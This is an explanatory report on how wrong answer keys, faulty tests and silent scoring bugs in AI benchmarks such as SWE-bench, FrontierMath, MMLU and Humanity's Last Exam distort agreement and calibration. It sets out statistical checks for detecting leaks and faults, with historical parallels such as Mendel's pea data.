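Agreement with an answer key depends on the key and the scoring code as well as on the grader. In 2025 and 2026, auditors found serious faults in several well-known AI benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test models that answer questions or write software, not models that grade, but the error count works the same way if the model states how likely its own answer is to be right. Of the cases below, only the correction of Humanity's Last Exam included measurements of stated confidence. The error-count results for the others are hypothetical, calculated from assumed confidences.

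### How wrong labels change the expected agreement

Suppose a calibrated judge gives 95% confidence on each of 200 yes-or-no items, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The judge and the key agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. That means 19 expected disagreements, compared with ten if the key were perfect. The chance of no disagreements would be about one in 28,500 with a perfect key and is about one in 470 million with 5% of the labels wrong.

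For any confidence c and share e of wrong labels, the chance that the judge disagrees with the label is:

(1 − c) + e(2c − 1)

The second term is the effect of the wrong labels. It is largest for confident verdicts and zero at 50% confidence, because a verdict with an even chance of being right matches a wrong label as often as a right one. For the earlier judge with nine errors in 200 answers, if 5% of the labels were wrong, the expected number of disagreements would rise from 26 to about 33. The shortage of disagreements would grow from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations.

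This calculation assumes that the judge and the people who wrote the key make unrelated mistakes. If misleading items misled both, so that the ten wrong labels in the first example were on exactly the ten items the judge got wrong, agreement would be perfect without any leak. Evaluators can check for shared mistakes by relabeling a random sample that includes items on which the judge and the key agree.

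### The honest ceiling

The honest ceiling is the highest agreement with the key expected from a grader or model without leaked information, given the key's errors. Suppose a programming benchmark has 500 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them reject correct work. A model that solves every task correctly passes 450, so the ceiling is 90%. A model that scores 94% has passed 470 tasks, so at least 20 of those have faulty tests.

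The ceiling is firm only if no honest solution can pass the faulty tests, and often a few can. For example, a model may guess a function name that a test requires but the task description leaves out. If honest solutions passed one in five of the faulty tasks, the expected ceiling would be 460 passes, or 92%.

Comparing a score with the ceiling doesn't require stated confidence, so it can expose a leak that makes a model both more accurate and more confident. An error count would miss such a leak. However, the comparison requires a good estimate of how many items are faulty.

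### Programming tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a bug or a missing feature, and the model has to change the project's code. Hidden tests are the grader, and the model passes only if its code passes all of them. The project's developers wrote many of these tests for their own fix.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct work, and models have seen some of the solutions in training.

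The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. For example, the tests for one task reject any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

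If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the total alone did not prove that anything was wrong. The individual results were more revealing, because GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

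Luck is unlikely to explain all 31 passes. If they are among the 82 faulty tasks, and as many as one in four honest attempts would pass such a task, the chance of 31 or more passes is below 1%. This assumes the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for tasks from the same project.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked questions, so a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

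OpenAI reported no stated confidences, but comparing expected and actual failures across all 500 tasks would probably have missed the leak. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each solution and is right about 90% of the time, so we expect 50 failures. If the tests for the 82 faulty tasks reject all its solutions, it fails about 124 tasks. If it instead passes 31 of those 82 from memory, it still fails about 93 and looks overconfident. It would have to pass 74 of them to bring its failures down to the expected 50.

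OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels 249 were broken.

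Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The agents judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. The table leaves these tasks out because they do not lower the ceiling. It does include a separate audit of the whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this audit found 15% to 24% of tasks to be unsolvable.

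| Estimate | Tasks that reject correct work | Honest ceiling | Passes above the ceiling at a score of 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | 170 | 76.7% | 26 |
| OpenAI's engineers | 180 | 75.4% | 36 |
| Separate audit, high estimate | 175 | 76% | 31 |
| Separate audit, low estimate | 110 | 85% | None |

The best score is above the ceiling under three of the four estimates, but by at most five percentage points. A leak could explain this, or many of the tasks could be unfair but not impossible, so that a strong model can sometimes guess what the tests require. OpenAI had found less evidence of memorized solutions in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified, which favours the second explanation.

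### Wrong keys in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that a program marks by checking the model's final answer. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, released a corrected version on June 12, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

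This was far more than earlier checks had suggested. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about one in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, used an error rate of 10%, which it called conservative and which implies an honest ceiling of 90%. The ceiling was really 58% if all 147 faulty problems rejected right answers, and higher if some of the errors did not affect the answer.

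Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the correction raised scores for all models but left the rankings mostly intact. On the old version, a well-calibrated model would have had more errors than its confidence implied. Suppose a model was 80% sure of each answer and right on 80% of the sound problems. Its confidence would have implied 70 errors in 350 problems, but scoring with the old key would have produced about 188.

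Problems like these have so many possible wrong answers that a model's answer matching a wrong one in the key would be strong evidence of a leak. A model that often gave the wrong answers in the old version's key would probably have seen that key.

Evaluators can also find errors by checking where models disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one.

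The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already found 34 of these errors, and the other 29 were new. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose neither the key's answer nor the models'.

Unanimous disagreement with the key was thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key in this study, but it missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models agreed on a different answer from the original key for only 34 of them. On the other 51, at least one model chose the wrong keyed answer or the models chose different alternatives.

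All 12 models answered these 61 questions correctly and were marked wrong, so correcting the keys would raise every model's score by the same 1.1 percentage points and leave the differences between them unchanged. But the wrong keys can make a calibrated model look overconfident. A calibrated model that was 97% sure of each answer would make about 162 errors in 5,406 questions. The wrong keys would add 61 errors, putting the total almost five standard deviations above the expected number.

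At least 114 of the keys were wrong, including the 85 corrected earlier and the 29 new corrections. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score at most about 97.9% against those keys.

An audit of medical questions found that agreement among models was less reliable. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing any tested model's answer. These were 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 tested models got wrong, and 60 chosen at random from those all 12 got right. Its flag on a key stood only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected it. Of 136 flags, 125 stood.

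On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the 12 models gave the same answer. The second reviewer upheld the flag on 59 of them, and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' on only 45. Requiring eight models to agree is weaker than requiring all 12, and the questions may also be harder than MMLU's.

On questions where the leading models disagreed, 60 flags held up, but only four of those keys were plainly wrong. Two more were outdated, 15 questions had an equally good alternative answer, and 39 were ambiguous. Labeling keys as right or wrong does not describe the last two groups well, because a calibrated model could reasonably give two answers about 50% each.

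Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models moved 0.3 points apart. Corrections can change rankings much more. *Fantastic Bugs* reports a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after a revision.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) also explains that such errors last so long because having experts review all 14,000 MMLU questions, which span 57 subjects, is prohibitively expensive.

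### A corrected benchmark with recorded confidence

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Its standard instructions ask the model for a confidence with each answer, so researchers can measure how a faulty answer key affects calibration. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and set aside 689 whose validity they could not settle.

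The researchers then tested models on the original and corrected versions. The table shows results for four models on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed. The calibration error ranges from 0 to 100 and, like expected calibration error, does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
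|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70 | 28 |

On the full set of text questions, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 percentage points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10.

Before the correction, almost all of the calibration error must have been overconfidence, because a model that is right 14% of the time has little room to be underconfident. GPT-5.2's mean confidence on these questions was at most about 77%. Suppose it was 75% both before and after the correction. That confidence implies 25 errors per 100 questions, compared with 86 under the original key and 48 under the corrected one. In that case, more than half of the apparent excess errors came from faults in the benchmark, but the model was still clearly overconfident.

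The reported size of the change is reliable only if the corrections are right. The experts had answers from several leading models as evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards typical model answers. Alibaba, whose staff did the work, also makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the tested models. Its gain of 34 points was the median of the seven models in the results, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

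Low confidence was a weak sign of a faulty question. Fixing errors in the questions themselves raised the models' mean confidence by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Zhai and colleagues present this as evidence that confidence can help diagnose faulty items, but a difference of that size would be hard to see on a single question. A model also has no reason to be less confident when the question is sound and only the answer key is wrong.

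### Confident learning

A confident answer that contradicts the label is a better clue to a wrong key than low confidence. Confident learning, a method published in 2021, uses such disagreements to find wrong labels and estimate how many there are:

1. Split the labelled items into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, use it to give label probabilities for the remaining part, and repeat until every item has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
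2. For each label, take the items that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an item if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Count the flagged items for each pair of labels to estimate how often one label stands where the other belongs.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for "correct" and 0.80 for "incorrect". The method flags an answer marked "correct" in the key if the model gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.85, but not if it gives 0.70. Because the thresholds come from the model's average confidence, the method can tolerate a model that is generally too cautious or too sure about one label.

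*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares confident learning with a new method on image datasets with known label errors. The new method examines each image's gradient, which shows how training on that image would change each part of the network. A wrongly labelled image's gradient still somewhat resembles those of its true class, so the method flags an image if its gradient fits another label better.

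| | Confident learning | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra models to train | 4 | None |
| Time on the smaller datasets | About 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Share of flagged labels that were wrong | 85% | 94% |
| Estimated number of wrong labels, relative to the true number | 93% | 74% |

Confident learning gave the better estimate of the total, while the gradient method raised fewer false alarms. On one dataset with clean labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images and the gradient method 1.0%. The gradient method needs access to the model's internals, so it would not work for a judge available only through a company's interface.

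The same experiments show why a model must not check labels it trained on. Li and colleagues measured how often a model disagreed with the labels of its own training images after two passes over the data and again after 40.

| Share of labels that were wrong | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
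| 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two passes through the training data, the model had learned what the images showed, and its predictions differed from about as many labels as were wrong. After 40 passes, it had memorized the wrong labels too. If a judge had similarly memorized its answer key, confident learning would find almost none of the key's errors.

An error count would probably not reveal the memorization either, because a model gives high probability to labels it has memorized. Comparing the model's score with the honest ceiling would reveal it. With 39.4% of the labels wrong, a model that identified every image correctly would match 60.6% of the labels, and this one matched 99.4%. Benchmarks rarely contain so many errors, but the comparison also works with fewer if an independent audit has established which labels are wrong.

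### Scoring code that fails without an error message

Scoring code can produce wrong results even when the answer key is correct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated results from two public leaderboards using their published files, without rerunning any models.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two kinds of agent software, one written for this benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than the benchmark-specific one.

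The accuracy gap between the two agents came from how their conversations ended. The scoring code compares the database with the reference result only if the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. The code therefore graded only 51% of the general-purpose agent's attempts, compared with 98% of the specialized agent's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu replayed the saved actions and graded every attempt under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

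HAL recorded no stated confidence for these attempts. If it had, an error count would have easily revealed this fault. Suppose a calibrated agent is 50% sure of success on each of 100 attempts, and 49 of them go ungraded. The benchmark would record about 25 successes instead of 50, five standard deviations too few. Splitting the count would also locate the fault, since the ungraded attempts would include no successes.

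Liu recommends a simpler check that doesn't require stated confidence, in which leaderboards publish the share of attempts that the grader actually scored. Some benchmarks already separate kinds of failure. For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers from refusals and from replies that hit the length limit.

HAL's files had another fault that could mislead a model used as a judge. The scoring code works out the reference result by carrying out the correct actions in the same environment the agent used, and the environment added those actions to the agent's record. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A judge reading these records would see the reference solution presented as the agent's work, and could easily pass an agent that had done nothing.

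The maintainers of HAL confirmed the faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. As of November 3, 2026, the archived files had not changed.

The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. Its software can regrade old recordings under newer rules. It checks the agent's name to decide how to replay a recording of a telephone-support task. Four files came from an agent whose name differed slightly from the expected one, so the software rebuilt the environment without the tools the simulated customer needed. Every action that used those tools failed, but the software only printed warnings and continued. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A file with the expected agent name kept its old score, which confirmed the cause.

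An error count would have shown a huge excess of errors here, but comparing the scores before and after would also have revealed the problem. Smaller changes are easier to overlook. When the benchmark's developers revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, regrading 800 old attempts changed 77 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the models' total scores moved less than the individual results did, by between −7 and +2.5 points, but two models still swapped places.

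### Faults that raise scores

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring code that counts failures as successes. Some TAU-bench Airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The agent should recognize this and leave the booking alone. An agent that returns only empty responses also changes nothing, so the scoring code counts it as successful. This agent passed 38% of all the Airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

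An error count could detect this fault if the agent's confidence reflected whether it had done the job. An agent that did nothing would then give each of the 50 tasks a probability near zero, but would pass 19. A working agent would show a smaller surplus. Suppose it gives each task a 50% chance of success and is calibrated, and the fault gives it a pass on those 19 tasks regardless of what it tells the customer. It would pass about 34 or 35 tasks instead of the expected 25, a result with a p-value below 0.01.

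The same researchers checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. In seven of them, a passing result did not reliably mean the agent had completed the task. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write correct code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its tests were not thorough enough. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, overstated it by 5.2 points because its text comparison was faulty.

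Besides rejecting some correct work, SWE-bench Verified's tests accept some incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find these tasks because it covered only those that o3 often failed.

### Testing for too many errors as well as too few

In most of these cases, the fault made correct work count as wrong. A test that detects only too few errors would have missed the faulty keys in FrontierMath, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, the ungraded attempts on HAL and the failed replays on τ²-bench. Faults that lower scores may be overrepresented here, because people investigate failures more than successes. Both the MMLU study and OpenAI's audits began with items that models had failed or that a filter had flagged. Zhu and colleagues checked whether passes were deserved and found large faults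 that raised scores.

Evaluators who want to find both kinds of fault need a two-sided test. For the judge with 26 expected errors in 200 answers, a two-sided test at a threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm at about 13 errors or fewer and at about 39 or more. If a random 5% of the key were wrong, about 33 of the judge's answers would differ from the key, usually too few for an alarm. If 10% were wrong, about 41 would differ, and the test would raise an alarm about two-thirds of the time.

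Two faults can still cancel out if one raises the pass count and the other lowers it. The agent that is 50% sure of each airline task passes about 34.5 of the 50 because of the impossible tasks. If the scoring code also left 28% of its attempts ungraded, it would record about 25 passes, which is what the agent's confidence implies. Counting graded and ungraded attempts separately, and possible and impossible tasks separately, would reveal both faults.

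A two-sided test also raises more false alarms if it assumes stated confidence is accurate, because models normally make more errors than their confidence implies on hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing results with the clean set solves this problem in both directions. If a grader's surplus is much lower on the benchmark than on equally difficult clean items, the evaluator should look for wrong labels, overly strict tests and ungraded items. If it is much higher, leaked labels and overly lenient tests are more likely.

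## How much an improbably good result should raise suspicion

If a calibrated grader gives 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and its errors are independent, it has about a one in 38,000 chance of making no errors. This is not the probability that the evaluation is sound, because the calculation already assumes a sound evaluation and a calibrated grader. To find the probability of a fault, an evaluator also has to estimate how common faults are and how well other explanations account for a perfect score.

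### The probability of a fault

Bayes' theorem combines these estimates. Each explanation has a prior, its probability before anyone sees the result. Multiplying the prior by the chance of a perfect score under that explanation gives the explanation's weight. Dividing that weight by the sum of all the weights gives the explanation's probability after the result.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a perfect score | Weight | Probability afterwards |
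|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the evaluation | 2% | 50% | 0.0100 | 43% |
| Honest grader that is really right 98% of the time | 10% | 0.98^100 = 13.3% | 0.0133 | 57% |
| Calibrated grader, right 90% of the time | 88% | 0.9^100 = 0.0027% | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

The weights add up to 0.0233, so the probability of a fault is 0.0100/0.0233, or 43%. The perfect score almost rules out a calibrated grader, but underconfidence is still the most likely explanation.

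The fault makes a perfect score about 19,000 times as likely as calibration does, but only 3.8 times as likely as underconfidence does (50% against 13.3%). Underconfidence was five times as probable as a fault before the result, so it remains slightly more probable. The p-value doesn't help with this comparison because it concerns only the calibrated grader.

The priors are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often evaluations have faults that produce perfect scores. The next table shows how the posterior probability of a fault changes with the prior.

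| Prior for a fault | If the prior for underconfidence is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16% | 65% |
| 2% | 43% | 88% |
| 5% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% | 97% |

A clean comparison set can justify the lower prior for underconfidence. Suppose the grader marks 30 clean items of the same difficulty and makes three errors. The probability of that result is 23.6% if the grader is right 90% of the time and 1.9% if it is right 98% of the time. The result therefore favours calibration by a factor of about 12.5, which cuts the prior for underconfidence from 10% to about 0.9%. With a prior of 1%, the weight of underconfidence is 0.0013, and the probability of a fault rises to 0.0100/0.0114, or 88%.

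The probability of a fault also depends on the other assumptions. If the underconfident grader is really right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect score is 37%, and the probability of a fault falls from 43% to 21%. If it is right only 95% of the time, the probability of a fault rises to 94%. Partial faults, such as a leak of some of the labels, rarely produce perfect scores. If a fault produced a perfect score only 5% of the time, the probability of a fault after seeing one would be 7%.

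Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. Under the earlier assumption of groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, a calibrated grader has a 1.2% chance of a perfect score, and a grader that is right 98% of the time has a 42% chance. The probability of a fault is then only 16%, about the same as the probability that the grader is calibrated and got lucky. Cutting the prior for underconfidence to 1% raises the probability of a fault to only 39%. An evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation before drawing any conclusion from a perfect score.

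### When more agreement lowers confidence

Evaluators also use agreement with the key to decide whether a grader is good enough to use. When a fault is possible, further matches beyond a certain point become evidence of the fault rather than of a good grader. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect with a model in which a measurement has a small chance of being in a hidden failure state, where it gives the same kind of result whether or not the hypothesis is true.

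For a hypothesis H, the model adds up two ways of getting the observed results:

weight of H = P(H, no failure) × P(results given H, no failure) + P(H, failure) × P(results given H, failure)

The alternative hypothesis has a weight of the same form. The probability of H is H's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

Their simplest example is a Roman pot found in Britain, which is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After n positive tests, the weights are:

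Britain: 0.495 × 0.7^n + 0.005 × 0.9^n

Italy: 0.495 × 0.3^n + 0.005 × 0.9^n

In the second example, witnesses try to pick out a criminal at a police identity parade. From an experiment with a staged crime, Gunn and colleagues take a 52% chance that a witness identifies a guilty suspect. They put the chance for an innocent suspect at 13%, by assuming that a witness who picks the wrong person chooses at random among six people. In 1% of parades, something draws attention to the suspect, and each witness picks that person 90% of the time, guilty or not. The prior probability of guilt is 50%. The formula gives these results when every test is positive or every witness picks the suspect:

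| Number of tests or witnesses | Probability that the pot is British | Probability that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 91% | 94% |
| 5 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 62% | 50% |

The probability of guilt is highest with three unanimous witnesses, and it never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so the chance that 13 of them all pick a guilty suspect in a fair parade is 0.52^13, or about one in 5,000. In a biased parade, the chance that all 13 pick the suspect is 25%. After 13 unanimous identifications, there is therefore a 96% probability that the parade was biased, and a biased parade provides no evidence of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

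The paper connects this with an ancient Jewish rule that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty. Gunn and colleagues assume that a judge in a fair trial condemns 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, and that a judge in a biased trial condemns 95% of both. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is above 99.9% when 18 of the 23 judges vote guilty, but only 59% when all 23 do. The model treats the judges' votes as independent, which Gunn and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people who confer.

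The same formula applies to a grader. Suppose an evaluator thinks a grader is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time), and there is a 1% chance that the scoring code counts every verdict as a match. After 15 matches in a row, the probability that the grader is good is 94%, close to its maximum. It falls to 60% after 50 matches and returns to 50% after 100. By then the scoring code is almost certainly broken, so the matches provide no information about the grader.

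The fall to 50% depends on the details of the failure. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80%. If the test still worked on contaminated pots, but less well, the probability would fall and then rise again as results accumulated. A leak that affects only half the items is like this last case, because the grader's performance on the other half is still informative.

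The chance of a hidden failure also limits how much an evaluator can trust a very small p-value. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a program that checks whether a number is prime. Each round has at most a one in four chance of passing a non-prime, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 2^−128. But a memory error could change one bit of the program and make it accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program left in memory for a month. That is more than 2^80 times the intended risk, and extra rounds cannot reduce it. Similarly, a p-value of one in 11 billion for an evaluation assumes that the evaluation software worked.

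### Mendel's peas

The best-known dispute over results that fit a theory too well concerns Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with about 29,000 pea plants founded genetics. Mendel's theory predicts fixed ratios among the offspring of hybrids, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* that the published counts were closer to these ratios than would be expected by chance.

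Fisher used the chi-square statistic, which squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Mendel counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled seeds, where a 3:1 ratio predicts 5,493 and 1,831. Both counts are off by 19, so chi-square is 361/5,493 + 361/1,831, or 0.26. If the theory is right, chi-square should on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary independently, which is one here.

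| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 |
| Composition of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 |
| Examples of variation between plants | 20 | 12.49 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 |

The total is about half of what it should be. Fisher put the probability of a larger value at 0.99993, so a fit this close or closer should occur seven times in 100,000. He probably used a standard approximation, z = √(2 × 41.61) − √(2 × 84 − 1), which gives −3.80 and the same probability. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got a probability of about two in 100,000, so Fisher had slightly understated how improbable the fit was.

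A second finding is more incriminating. To test whether a plant with the dominant trait also carried the recessive form, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive trait. A carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of producing ten offspring without it, so Mendel should have misclassified some carriers. Among 600 plants, he should have counted about 377 carriers and 223 non-carriers. He reported 399 and 201, almost exactly the 400 and 200 that the theory predicts without this correction. The experiment with three traits showed the same pattern, and Fisher calculated that a combined deviation this large in that direction should occur once in 444 trials. Mendel's data matched his expectations where an honest count should have differed, much like a grader that matches the wrong labels in an answer key.

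Fisher considered several innocent explanations. Mendel might have classified discoloured seeds in the theory's favour when he was unsure, but that would not explain the results for whole plants. He might have unconsciously chosen larger plants, which could have been carriers more often, but the three-trait experiment involved no such choice. Fisher thought it possible that Mendel was "deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected".

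Later explanations have mostly questioned Fisher's assumptions. Some biologists proposed that pea pollen forms in a way that makes ratios vary less than chance would predict. Others suggested that Mendel stopped counting when the numbers looked good, or discarded plants that seemed contaminated. Pires and Branco proposed that Mendel repeated an experiment when the first result fitted poorly and reported only the better of the two. In their model, he repeated any experiment whose p-value was below a cut-off. The best-fitting cut-off was 0.20, which implies repeating about 17 of 84 experiments. Under this rule, a total at least as low as Mendel's has a probability of about 34%.

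The evidence that Mendel did this is indirect. Mendel described repeating one experiment after a result of 60 to 40, but he published both results. The paper also mentions further experiments without giving their counts.

The p-value also depends on the test. Pires and Branco calculated a separate p-value for each of 84 comparisons and checked whether these were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be if the theory is right. This check gave a p-value of 0.0036, which still suggests a problem but is about 180 times the probability from the chi-square total.

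Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that the close fit comes from how later statisticians grouped the data. Anthony Edwards had calculated a chi-square total of 48.9 for 84 ratios. Ellis and colleagues added four single-plant ratios that Edwards had left out and got a total between 86 and 91 for 88 ratios, almost exactly as expected. But Mendel had given these four as examples of extreme results, such as a plant with 43 round seeds and two angular ones. They account for about 41 of the new total, which is nearly all of the increase. Adding results because they were extreme is no more valid than dropping them for that reason.

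Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They also examined 64 ratios without the single-plant examples and found no significant departure from the expected distribution. However, Fisher's total without those examples was 29.1 on 64 degrees of freedom, which is still far too low under the original assumptions. Ellis and colleagues are more persuasive when they question those assumptions. Two of the traits may come from the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have treated them as independent, and Mendel openly left out some small experiments that fitted less well.

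Pea geneticists remain divided over Mendel's data, according to *Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022). Norman Weeden compared Mendel's ratios with those that other pea geneticists had published since 1927, which did not fit the expected ratios unusually well. The later ratios serve as a clean comparison set, and they rule out a peculiarity of peas. Weeden thinks the most likely explanation is biased scoring of ambiguous plants, falsification by an assistant, or both, while Ellis and colleagues see nothing remarkable in the data. Neither side doubts Mendel's laws, and a grader's verdicts may likewise be right even if its agreement with the key is too high to be genuine.

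### The test of excess significance

A similar dispute concerns scientific papers in which too many studies succeed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A study's power is the probability that it will get a significant result if the effect is real. If ten studies each have 50% power, about five should be significant. If all ten are, the researchers may have left out failures or tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

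Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, proposed a test for this. As Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, sets it out, the expected number of significant results E is the sum of the studies' power. With O significant results among n studies, the test statistic is:

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

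The p-value for A comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For ten significant results out of ten with 50% power, A = 25/5 + 25/5 = 10, and the p-value is 0.0016.

This calculation is nearly the same as the error count for graders, but it uses power instead of stated confidence. For the judge with nine errors in 200 answers, where 26 were expected, A is 12.8. The formula assigns every verdict the average probability of error, so it is slightly less sensitive than the exact calculation.

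Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They called the test exploratory and advised caution because it may depend on prior assumptions. Greg Francis later used it to criticize individual psychology papers, which drew strong objections. In *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, Etz (2014) collected several of these objections from a journal's special issue and concluded that the test cannot achieve its goals.

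One objection is that nobody knows the true power. In the example with ten studies, raising the assumed power from 50% to 80% raises the p-value from 0.0016 to 0.11. Analysts often estimate power from the published effects, which are too large if failures went unpublished. Groß considers power calculated this way so misleading that readers should disregard it.

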